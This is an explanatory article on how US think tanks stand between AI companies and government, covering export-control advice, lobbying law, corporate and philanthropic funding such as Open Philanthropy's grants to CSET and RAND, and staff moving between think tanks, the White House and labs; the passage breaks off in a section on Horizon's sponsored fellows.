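# Think tanks between AI companies and government: funding, staff, influence and independence

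## What think tanks do between AI companies and government

A think tank produces policy research and advice for government and the public but is not a government department, a company or a political party. In January 2021 Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, urged the United States and its allies to slow China's progress in computer chips by denying it the machines, materials and software that advanced chip factories need (Khan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2021). Khan later worked in the White House as a director at the National Security Council, according to a biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on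 Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

That order of events does not show that the brief caused the rules. Officials may have wanted similar controls anyway, and the two texts differ in places. Khan advised governments to allow most chip exports to China for peaceful commercial use, whereas the Commerce Department added certain high-performance chips to its control list. Khan later advised the Secretary of Commerce on AI and then returned to think-tank work at the Institute for Progress (IFP), according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. In late 2025, IFP published two assessments of whether the United States should sell Nvidia's AI chips to China.

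The AI labs on the other side of this exchange are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A think tank acts as an intermediary when it carries information, proposals or people between the labs and government and adds its own judgement. Much of the work is ordinary desk research. Think tanks also draft rules, send witnesses to congressional hearings and host meetings where officials explain their plans. In December 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held a public conversation with Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser for AI. His host introduced him as a former senior fellow at CSET, according to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

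### Types of think tank

American think tanks that work on AI differ in legal form and in who pays them.

| Type | Examples | Legal form | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contract research | RAND | Independent non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies | Government contracts |
| University centre | CSET | Part of Georgetown University | Philanthropic grants |
| Donor-funded security institute | Center for a New American Security (CNAS), CSIS | Independent non-profit | Foundations, companies, governments and individuals |
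| Ideological or industry-friendly institute | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), R Street Institute, American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | Independent non-profit | Foundations, companies and individuals |

A think tank's source of income affects how its projects start. A federal agency that hires RAND agrees on the research question with it in advance and may keep the result classified. Researchers at a university centre choose more of their own subjects, within the purposes of the foundation's grant. CNAS and CSIS take money from many donors, including companies with matters awaiting decisions by officials who attend their events.

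The last row groups institutes by outlook rather than legal form. R Street argues for free markets and limited government, AEI is broadly conservative, and ITIF favours policies it expects to speed up innovation, so it often opposes proposed technology rules. But a centre that presses for tighter export controls or safety rules also starts from a view of what government should do, and a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may care about a think tank's findings as much as a company that fears regulation does.

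The types also overlap. RAND has federal contracts but also takes philanthropic money for some of its AI research. Julia Black writes in The Information that a newer wave of think tanks has become prominent under the second Trump administration, and that many of them have direct ties to the technology industry through their funding and board members. Like the older institutes, they write research papers and policy proposals, on subjects including AI development, government spending and energy infrastructure.

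### Why officials and AI labs turn to them

From 1974 to 1995, Congress had its own research office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators independent analysis of subjects as different as acid rain and the accuracy of polygraph tests (Moran, 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*). The new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it. Moran argues that legislators have since had very few trustworthy sources on technology, and that the industry's lobbyists have filled the gap. By his account, six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

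Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on the executive branch, and he wants Congress to rebuild the office. His account is somewhat too bleak. Congress still has the Congressional Research Service, and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019. But Congress doesn't have enough specialists to follow a field that changes within months. Executive agencies have a related problem because they compete with the labs for engineers while paying civil-service salaries.

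Khan's brief shows what an outside researcher can offer an official in that position. Making chips takes more than 1,000 steps in numerous countries. Khan reduced this to a short list of "chokepoints", inputs that China needed and that only the United States and its allies could supply, and arranged the possible controls in a decision tree. The appendices cover the Chinese revenue of the companies that would lose sales. An official could in principle commission the same work inside government, but it would require someone who had the time and knew the industry. Khan had studied physics and practised law at technology companies.

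AI companies know more than anyone else about how they train their models and what those models can do, but a company that offers evidence on its own regulation has an obvious conflict of interest. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names two. Companies that share data directly with one another risk an antitrust investigation, and companies that share it with government must trust that no regulator will later use it against them. The paper concludes that a demonstrably neutral private body is somewhat better placed to receive such information, and cites the Frontier Model Forum as an existing example.

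The argument is about private governance bodies, but part of it applies to think tanks, which cannot punish a lab for what it tells them. For the public, this is also a weakness, because a body that cannot punish a lab usually cannot compel it to disclose anything either, so it learns what the lab chooses to share. The Frontier Model Forum is an imperfect example of neutrality, because AI companies founded and fund it.

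### Honest brokers and issue advocates

A think tank's neutrality depends partly on the kind of advice it gives. *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke, describes several roles for experts, two of which matter most for think tanks. An honest broker widens, or at least clarifies, officials' choices and leaves the decision to them, while an issue advocate argues for a particular choice.

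The Office of Technology Assessment came close to the first role. Its reports typically set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. Khan's brief is an example of the second, since it recommends what governments should do. But it also sets out numbered options, from controls on lithography machines alone (the tools that print circuits onto chips) to controls on access to cloud computing, and discusses how China might respond. A reader who disagreed with Khan's recommendation could still use his options to argue for a narrower policy.

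Pielke regarded both roles as legitimate in a democracy. He objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as though it followed from the science alone. This suggests a practical test for think tanks, whether they favour regulation or oppose it. Readers should be able to see where the findings stop and the recommendation begins, and the rejected options should be described fairly. The test matters more when a funder has an interest in the outcome, but an author without such a funder can fail it too.

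### Lobbyists, trade associations and other neighbours

Several other kinds of organisation also stand between AI labs and officials, and people often confuse them with think tanks.

GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* gives the legal definition of a lobbyist as someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A trade association does similar work for a group of companies. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. Officials know that lobbyists and trade associations represent whoever pays them, whereas a think tank presents its conclusions as its own.

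A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money to elect or defeat candidates. A super PAC may spend without limit if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and the law bars such charities from taking any part in election campaigns, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains.

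Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test what AI models can do and report the results. These results often end up in policy debates, but the evaluators mainly produce measurements, and they depend on the labs for access to the models. A lab's policy staff speak for the company. Some of them write papers that a think tank could have published, and a think tank with a large corporate donor may reach the same conclusions as that donor's lobbyists. In such cases, the think tank's work differs from the company's in who could have stopped its publication.

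### The legal line between research and lobbying

US tax law allows a 501(c)(3) charity to do some lobbying. The IRS, the federal tax agency, warns that a charity risks its tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation are a "substantial part" of its activities. The limit is not a fixed percentage. According to its guidance, the IRS considers all the circumstances, including how much time paid staff and volunteers spend on lobbying and how much money the charity spends on it.

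Charities that want more certainty can choose a spending test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the allowance at 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, with lower percentages on further spending and a ceiling of $1 million a year. A think tank that spends $10 million on those purposes could spend $650,000 on lobbying. The ceiling applies to any think tank that spends more than $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies excessively over four years.

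These limits are looser than they seem because the law defines lobbying narrowly. Under the spending test, a message to a legislator counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. "Nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" does not count, even when the author takes a side. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) requires only that the work present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and that the charity not distribute it solely to people interested in one side.

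In one of the regulation's worked examples, an organisation publishes a balanced study of a pesticide, concludes that a pending Senate bill to ban it is a much-needed remedy, and names undecided senators on the committee. The study counts as research, but it would lose the exception if it added one sentence urging readers to write to those senators.

The tax definition of lobbying does not cover agency rules, because the IRS does not treat the actions of executive or administrative bodies as legislation. In another example from the regulation, an organisation sends an agency a complete set of proposed rules, and this does not count as lobbying. The exclusion matters for AI policy because the government has made some of its most important decisions, including chip export controls, through agency rules.

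A separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, does cover rules and executive orders. It requires organisations to register and report their lobbying but does not limit how much they do. Under guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, an organisation with in-house lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. The law firm Venable compares the Act with the tax code in Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026), and the two differ in how they treat some of the most common things think tanks do.

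| What the think tank does | Lobbying under tax law? | Lobbying contact under the Disclosure Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a balanced report that supports a bill | No | No |
| Sends a senator a letter in support of a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Testifies against a bill before a congressional committee, on its own initiative | Yes | No |
| Emails a White House official, unprompted, about a draft export rule | No | Yes |
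| Answers that official's written request for information on the rule, in writing | No | No |

The Act also covers contact with only some officials. In the executive branch, these are the President and Vice President, staff of the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees, and generals and admirals. A conversation with a career civil servant who drafts the technical details of an export rule would normally fall outside the Act. Venable's lawyers note that charities may also report their lobbying expenses under the tax definition. That definition leaves out most attempts to shape agency rules.

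### The scale of direct AI lobbying

Tanglis and O'Grady searched federal disclosure forms and found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. Because one lobbyist often serves several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. The rest involved unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients.

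The count includes lobbying on data centres and autonomous vehicles, and it gives a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year the same weight as one who worked on nothing else. It also misses people who described the same work in other words, such as "energy infrastructure". Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the surge in lobbying for Congress's failure to regulate. Its figures show who was present in Washington, which is not enough to establish what Congress would have done without the lobbying.

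Most of this lobbying does not come from the AI labs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 largest clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list, but the two labs' spending is rising quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put total AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025.

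Campaign donations are larger still. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on such spending. The donors do not all want the same policy. Dario Amodei, for example, gave to a committee that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

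Think tanks are thus one channel among several, and their influence is hard to judge from lobbying data. The Disclosure Act exempts their main products, which are publications, testimony and written answers to officials' questions. A research centre could therefore shape an export rule throughout its drafting without appearing in the forms that Tanglis and O'Grady searched.

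## Funding ties: company grants, philanthropy and government contracts

A think tank has a funding tie to the AI industry if it receives money or goods from an AI company, or from a donor whose wealth depends on one. The simplest tie is a company grant, for a particular project or for general costs. A company can also give in kind, for example by letting researchers use its AI models for free. Other ties come through a person or foundation that holds shares in an AI lab. The lab pays nothing and may not know of the gift, but the donor has more to give when the lab's value rises.

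This comparison includes government contracts, although they do not tie a think tank to an AI company, because a defence ministry that buys AI systems has its own interest in AI policy and some think tanks get most of their money from government. Government grants made up more than 70 percent of RAND's revenue in 2024, according to Impala, a database of non-profit finances. Impala's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* gives a figure of 10 percent for CSIS.

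### Grants and credits from companies

In August 2026 OpenAI announced $1 million in grants to 14 six-month policy projects, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. More than 400 people and organisations had applied, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The cash grants average about $71,000 per project, roughly enough to pay one experienced researcher for six months.

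The recipients of OpenAI's funding differ in outlook. AEI is working with the liberal Urban Institute on scenarios for how AI could disrupt employment. The centre-left Progressive Policy Institute is designing benefits that would follow workers from job to job, and the Tax Foundation is studying how AI could change the sources of public revenue. OpenAI also chose security organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and institutions in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. In a statement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described such groups as "laboratories of democracy" (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*).

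Unlike cash, credits can be spent only on OpenAI's models, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. The restriction hardly matters for a white paper on tax, but it matters more for Nanyang Technological University, which plans to use AI agents to simulate how households would respond to government payments. A team that builds such a system on one company's models has a practical reason to stay on good terms with that company. CNAS accepts goods and services as well as money, and its written condition for both is that it keeps full control over any content the gift helps to fund.

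Companies give larger sums as general donors. Most think tanks publish these gifts in ranges, and their lists cover different periods. CNAS reports contributions from October 2023 to September 2024, while the Brookings Institution's *Honor Roll* (2026) covers July 2024 to June 2025. CSIS's list, *Corporations*, is undated. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year but doesn't give ranges.

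| Company | CNAS | CSIS | Brookings | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $500,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $500,000–999,999 | Listed |
| Microsoft | $500,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 | Listed |
| Google or its parent, Alphabet | $250,000–499,999 | $100,000–249,999 | Not listed | Listed |
| Meta | $100,000–249,999 | $50,000–99,999 | $250,000–499,999 | Listed |
| Nvidia | $100,000–249,999 | $50,000–99,999 | Not listed | Listed |
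| Qualcomm | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 | Listed |
| Intel | $50,000–99,999 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| TSMC | Not listed | Not listed | $50,000–99,999 | Listed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Amazon's cloud division gave CNAS a further $100,000 to $249,999. Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025, according to Brookings (2026).

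Cloud companies and chip makers therefore matter much more to these four think tanks than OpenAI or Anthropic do. But Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so the two groups aren't fully separate. The chip makers have a direct interest in export controls, but the lists don't show what each gift was for. Amazon has business before the government on many subjects besides AI, and it might well support a foreign-policy institute even if it had never trained a model.

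Most of the gifts are also small relative to the recipients' budgets. According to Impala, CSIS had revenue of $59.8 million in 2024. If Nvidia made its gift that year, it was less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. All corporate gifts together would be a larger share, and technology companies may share some interests, but they also compete and disagree on policy.

Some company money reaches think tanks through other bodies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, gives to CNAS, CSIS and ITIF. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists between $200,000 and $499,999 from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded. CSET's larger donors include Google.org and Elon Musk's foundation, which each gave at least $1 million. Nvidia gave it less than $15,000. CSET also gives to CNAS, which lists it in the $100,000 to $249,999 range.

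The same lists include government donors. CNAS received at least $500,000 from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and smaller sums from other defence offices and from the governments of Japan, South Korea and other allies. Taiwan's representative office in Washington gave to CNAS and Brookings. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced chips, so its government has as much at stake in American chip policy as most companies on the lists.

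### Philanthropic grants

The largest known AI-related gifts to these think tanks came from Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its money. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy spent more than $580 million on work on catastrophic AI risk.

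Open Philanthropy funded the creation of CSET with a grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two grants for general support followed in 2021, one of $8 million and one of $38.9 million, bringing the total to about $102 million. An article on CSET's website gives the third grant as $42 million, without explaining the difference. CSET's donor list puts Open Philanthropy in a range that starts at $10 million, about a tenth of the total.

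CNAS's list has the same weakness. It places Open Philanthropy in its top range, $500,000 or more, with Amazon and Microsoft. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a grant of $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures also records a later three-year grant of $8.3 million. Spread evenly, these grants come to about $1.7 million and $2.8 million a year for work on AI alone.

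Open Philanthropy gave RAND the first gift in the series, $5.5 million, in April 2023. It let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money, and he used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, again at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among the training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

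Two more gifts followed in 2024, of $5 million and $2.5 million. A later gift of $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. The six gifts total $32 million. OpenAI's entire programme of cash grants in 2026 was worth less than a fifth of the first gift.

### How much of RAND's money is this?

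The two gifts of 2023 total $16 million, which equals 3.4 percent of RAND's total revenue for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. Cause IQ, a service that compiles non-profits' tax filings, lists that revenue as $467.2 million. Only the April gift, equal to 1.2 percent of the revenue, fell within that fiscal year. The second gift came in October, and RAND's fiscal year ends on 30 September, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

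The figure is higher when the two gifts are compared with other donations. RAND (2023) reported that a fundraising campaign had raised more than $311 million between March 2020 and May 2023, or about $98 million a year. The two gifts equal 16 percent of that annual average.

The most useful number would be the gifts' share of funding for RAND's AI and security work, but RAND breaks down its revenue by source, not by subject. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, a profile by a conservative project that tracks advocacy groups and their donors, offers a rough substitute. In fiscal 2022 RAND received $62.1 million from the office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies. The gifts, which were not part of that sum, equal 26 percent of it and about a fifth of the combined total.

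That denominator omits RAND's security research for the Army and the Air Force, and including it would lower the percentage. But most security research does not concern AI, and excluding the unrelated work would raise the percentage. If RAND's AI policy work cost a hypothetical $40 million a year, the two gifts would equal 40 percent of a year's costs.

The $16 million can therefore look trivial or very large. A defender of RAND can cite 3.4 percent and a critic 26 percent, and both figures are arithmetically correct. The lower one is right for judging whether Open Philanthropy could endanger RAND as an institution by withdrawing its funding, which it plainly could not. But RAND's total revenue is almost irrelevant to a researcher whose post depends on the research fund, or to a trainee in the programme that the April gift launched.

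Percentages also don't show how freely a think tank can spend the money. Matheny could direct the gifts to subjects for which RAND had no client, which he couldn't do with income from federal contracts. A few million dollars in gifts may change a research programme more than a much larger contract would.

### Selecting people who already agree

A funder can affect research by choosing whom to pay, without asking anyone to change a conclusion. The researchers it funds may be entirely honest, but those with other views get less money, publish less and have fewer staff to send to meetings with officials. Published advice therefore shifts toward the views of the funded researchers.

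Tobacco companies used this method on a large scale. In 1954 they set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to finance what they described as independent science. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), lawyers usually decided on its grants, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was of good quality. Outsiders learned of the motives behind it only in 1998, through litigation.

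Open Philanthropy publicly explained its support for CSET in 2019, writing that Matheny, CSET's founding director, was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. It said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Helen Toner, another founding director, had worked at Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that the funder selected for shared concerns, though foundations normally back people whose judgement they trust.

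The condition about Matheny was looser in practice than it sounds. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its $38.9 million in August 2021, after he had left for the White House early that year. But when Matheny became president of RAND, Open Philanthropy began to fund RAND as well, and cited his earlier record as a reason. It let him decide how to spend the money, so it was mainly choosing to back him.

The same selection occurs with think tanks that oppose regulation. A company that wants fewer rules has good reason to fund ITIF, but ITIF may have held its views long before any particular donor arrived. A match between a donor's interests and a think tank's conclusions is therefore weak evidence that money changed the conclusions. Distinguishing selection from influence requires comparing what the same researchers argued before and after a grant.

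### Steering the questions

Funders can also decide which questions get answered. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, most of the tobacco council's grants paid for research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the industry sought out projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Even if each study was sound, the programme as a whole drew attention away from cigarettes.

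Funders mostly steer AI policy research openly. A federal agency tells a contractor what it wants to know. OpenAI invited proposals to test, challenge or build on a policy paper it had published in April 2026, and applicants designed their own projects within the themes of economic opportunity and resilience. The resulting projects include some that could be inconvenient for AI companies, such as the Tax Foundation's study of tax options and a plan by the Institute for Security and Technology to define warning signs of AI systems that improve themselves without control. None of the 14 project summaries mentions export controls, legal liability for AI developers or licences for powerful models.

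That gap may not be deliberate, since a $1 million programme cannot cover everything. Still, a small think tank that spends six months on benefits for workers has less time for liability law. If several AI companies offered similar grants, too few researchers could end up studying the questions left out, even if no company had discouraged anyone from asking them.

CSET tries to limit funders' influence on its research by basing its agenda on policymakers' questions and its own staff's proposals. CNAS's corporate partnerships fall between a research contract and a donation. CNAS tells partners that they can "shape strategic policy conversations" and offers them benefits that include private briefings on particular issues. It keeps control of what it publishes, but a company that talks regularly with researchers may still affect which problems they consider urgent.

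### Self-censorship

Researchers may also avoid a subject or soften a sentence because they fear losing a grant, even if the donor has said nothing. This effect is the hardest to observe because outsiders can't see the papers that researchers chose not to write.

Research on tobacco offers some indirect support. Imperial Tobacco had regularly paid for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. It withheld the money after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite work linking industry money to universities' delay and inaction on tobacco control. The Toronto case shows that a donor punished its critics, and other recipients would have had reason to take note, but it does not show that anyone fell silent afterwards.

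The paper's main purpose is to compare large technology companies with tobacco companies, and its evidence for that comparison is weaker. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. Some overlap is almost inevitable in a field where companies employ many of the experts, and the count does not show what the organisers left out. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect and that they cannot prove the technology companies' intent.

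Think tanks may be more exposed to pressure from funders than universities are. A tenured professor keeps a salary when a grant ends, whereas many think-tank researchers do not. Longer grants should therefore give researchers more protection. CSET's first five-year grant gave its staff time to publish unwelcome findings before they had to think about renewal. A six-month project offers little protection if the think tank hopes for a second one. Having several donors with opposing interests would also reduce the danger, since a researcher who loses one can turn to another.

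CNAS's written condition keeps donors from controlling its content, but no contract can stop an author from guessing what a donor would like. Undisclosed funding makes the problem worse because readers who don't know the donors don't know which omissions to look for.

### A donor with shares in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving is a difficult case because its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the non-profit.

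The size of the holding is uncertain. The newspaper estimated only that it would be worth "billions of dollars". *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the company's value when it went public at $1.5 trillion. Each tenth of one percent was therefore worth $1.5 billion, so the holding could be anything from a small fraction of one percent to several percent. It is also not established that Good Ventures is the non-profit that holds the shares. If a private foundation does hold them, its annual tax return should eventually list them.

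Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, denied that his organisation works for Anthropic's interests. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He thought Coefficient had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, but he did not address the shares in his answer.

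The order of events supports them in part. Open Philanthropy made the grant that launched CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, and gave its concern about AI accidents and arms races as a reason. It also worried that early regulation of AI could do harm, and listed the chance that CSET would encourage it as a risk of the grant. A wish to raise the value of Anthropic shares cannot explain that grant. More likely, the same fears led Moskovitz and Tuna to pay for policy research and, later, to back a company that promised to put safety first. However, Open Philanthropy already had ties to one lab by 2019, as it had given $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, in 2017.

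Moving the shares to a non-profit removed the couple's personal gain, but the non-profit will have more to spend if Anthropic prospers, so a financial interest remains alongside the older motive. A rule that slowed all AI labs equally would probably reduce the value of the shares, while one that burdened Anthropic's competitors more could increase it. Moskovitz's call for everyone to slow down therefore goes against the financial interest. If Coefficient's grantees support rules that Anthropic also wants, either that interest or Coefficient's stated concerns could explain it. How they respond to proposals that fit those concerns but that Anthropic opposes would reveal more.

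Coefficient's possible future funding may be a stronger reason for caution than the existing shares. Pollard reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the new wealth from AI, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient was on course to give away about $2 billion in 2026. It hopes to advise donors with fifty times as much, which gives it a reason not to offend them, whoever holds the Moskovitz shares.

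Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much money will come, because the prospective donors will each decide for themselves. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If they then give on the scale that fundraisers expect, think tanks that work on AI may find few large philanthropic donors in the field who do not own part of a lab.

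## Staff rotation: careers, sponsored fellows and seats in a lab's governance

Think tanks spend much of their money on staff, many of whom later work in government or at an AI lab. Critics call this the revolving door, a phrase that covers three different arrangements. Often, a person leaves one of these employers to work for another. A sponsored fellow works in a government office or a think tank while an outside organisation pays the salary. In a cross-appointment, someone holds a think tank post and a role in an AI lab's governance at the same time.

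Someone who changes jobs keeps their knowledge and contacts but no longer answers to the old employer. A sponsored fellow takes instructions from the host office but is paid by the sponsor. A think-tank president who also helps to govern a lab owes duties to both organisations, and the lab may gain or lose from what the think tank publishes. US ethics law is strictest about officials who change jobs and barely covers people who hold positions at a think tank and a lab at the same time.

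### Successive jobs

Four careers show the usual routes between think tanks, government and the labs.

| Person | Before | In government | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET, 2019–2021 | White House technology and security posts, 2021–2022 | President of RAND, from 2022 |
| Kevin Wolf | Law practice | Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, 2010–2017 | Partner at the law firm Akin and non-resident fellow at CSET |
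| Tarun Chhabra | Fellow at CSET and Brookings | National Security Council, 2021–2025 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic, from 2025 |
| Dean Ball | Fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, April–August 2025 | Fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank |

Matheny had also worked in government before CSET. From 2015 to 2018 he directed IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services.

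Matheny, Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all went from CSET to the Biden White House, a large number for a centre that opened in 2019. This gave CSET's way of thinking about chips and AI several advocates inside government. Their hiring does not show as clearly that CSET changed what the administration wanted, because few Americans outside industry had studied the subject closely by 2021, and a president's staff hire people who already share their aims. The Trump administration also hired someone who shared its aims when it recruited Ball, a critic of strict AI regulation, who helped write its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

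The most useful thing these people bring is their knowledge. Wolf oversaw export licensing for seven years, so he can tell a CSET researcher whether Commerce could enforce a proposed control. But he also advises companies on export controls as a lawyer, and readers of his policy work need to know that.

Contacts matter almost as much. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, moved to RAND and in April 2023 drafted a plan for Congress to require licences for advanced AI systems. He said he shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023, quotes an email in which he told other policy groups that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document was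 not yet final.

The episode shows how much influence one well-connected researcher can have without publishing anything. It also leaves unclear whether the researcher was speaking for RAND. Staff who received the plan presumably took it seriously partly because its author worked there, but it had not gone through the review that RAND gives its reports.

Loyalty and future job prospects are harder to observe. An official who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to anger it, especially when the lab pays far more than the government does. Chhabra's move to Anthropic could look like a reward, since he had worked on technology policy that affected the company, but a shared view explains the move at least as well. Anthropic has publicly supported strict controls on chip sales to China, as did the administration he served.

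### The ethics rules on changing jobs

Executive-branch officials face different rules when they arrive, while they serve and after they leave. In their first year, they should normally stay out of matters that involve their former employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency gives permission. This regulation covers only matters with specific parties, such as a contract or one company's licence application, so it doesn't cover a general rule on chip exports. A think-tank researcher who had campaigned for such a rule could join the Commerce Department and help draft it the next day.

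A stricter law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars officials who are negotiating for a job from taking part in a matter in which the prospective employer has a financial interest. The law can apply to a regulation aimed at a single industry, so an official in job talks with Nvidia would have to stop work on a chip export rule.

Section 207 permanently bars former officials from contacting the government on someone else's behalf about a specific case they handled personally, such as a particular company's licence. Senior officials must also wait a year after leaving before asking their old agency for any official action on behalf of a new employer. The law regulates contact with officials, so it does not stop anyone from taking the job or from advising the colleagues who make the contact.

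Congress exempted university employees from the one-year ban when they speak for their university. A former senior Commerce official could therefore approach old colleagues immediately on behalf of CSET, which is part of Georgetown, but would have to wait a year to do so for CNAS, which does similar work on chips. The exemption probably made more sense when universities mostly approached agencies about research and student aid.

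These rules cover favours for an employer. The more common worry about think tanks is that officials bring a settled view of policy with them, which no ethics statute forbids. A ban would be odd, because voters elect presidents partly to appoint people with particular views.

### Horizon's sponsored fellows

Politico's article was mostly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023 it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows.

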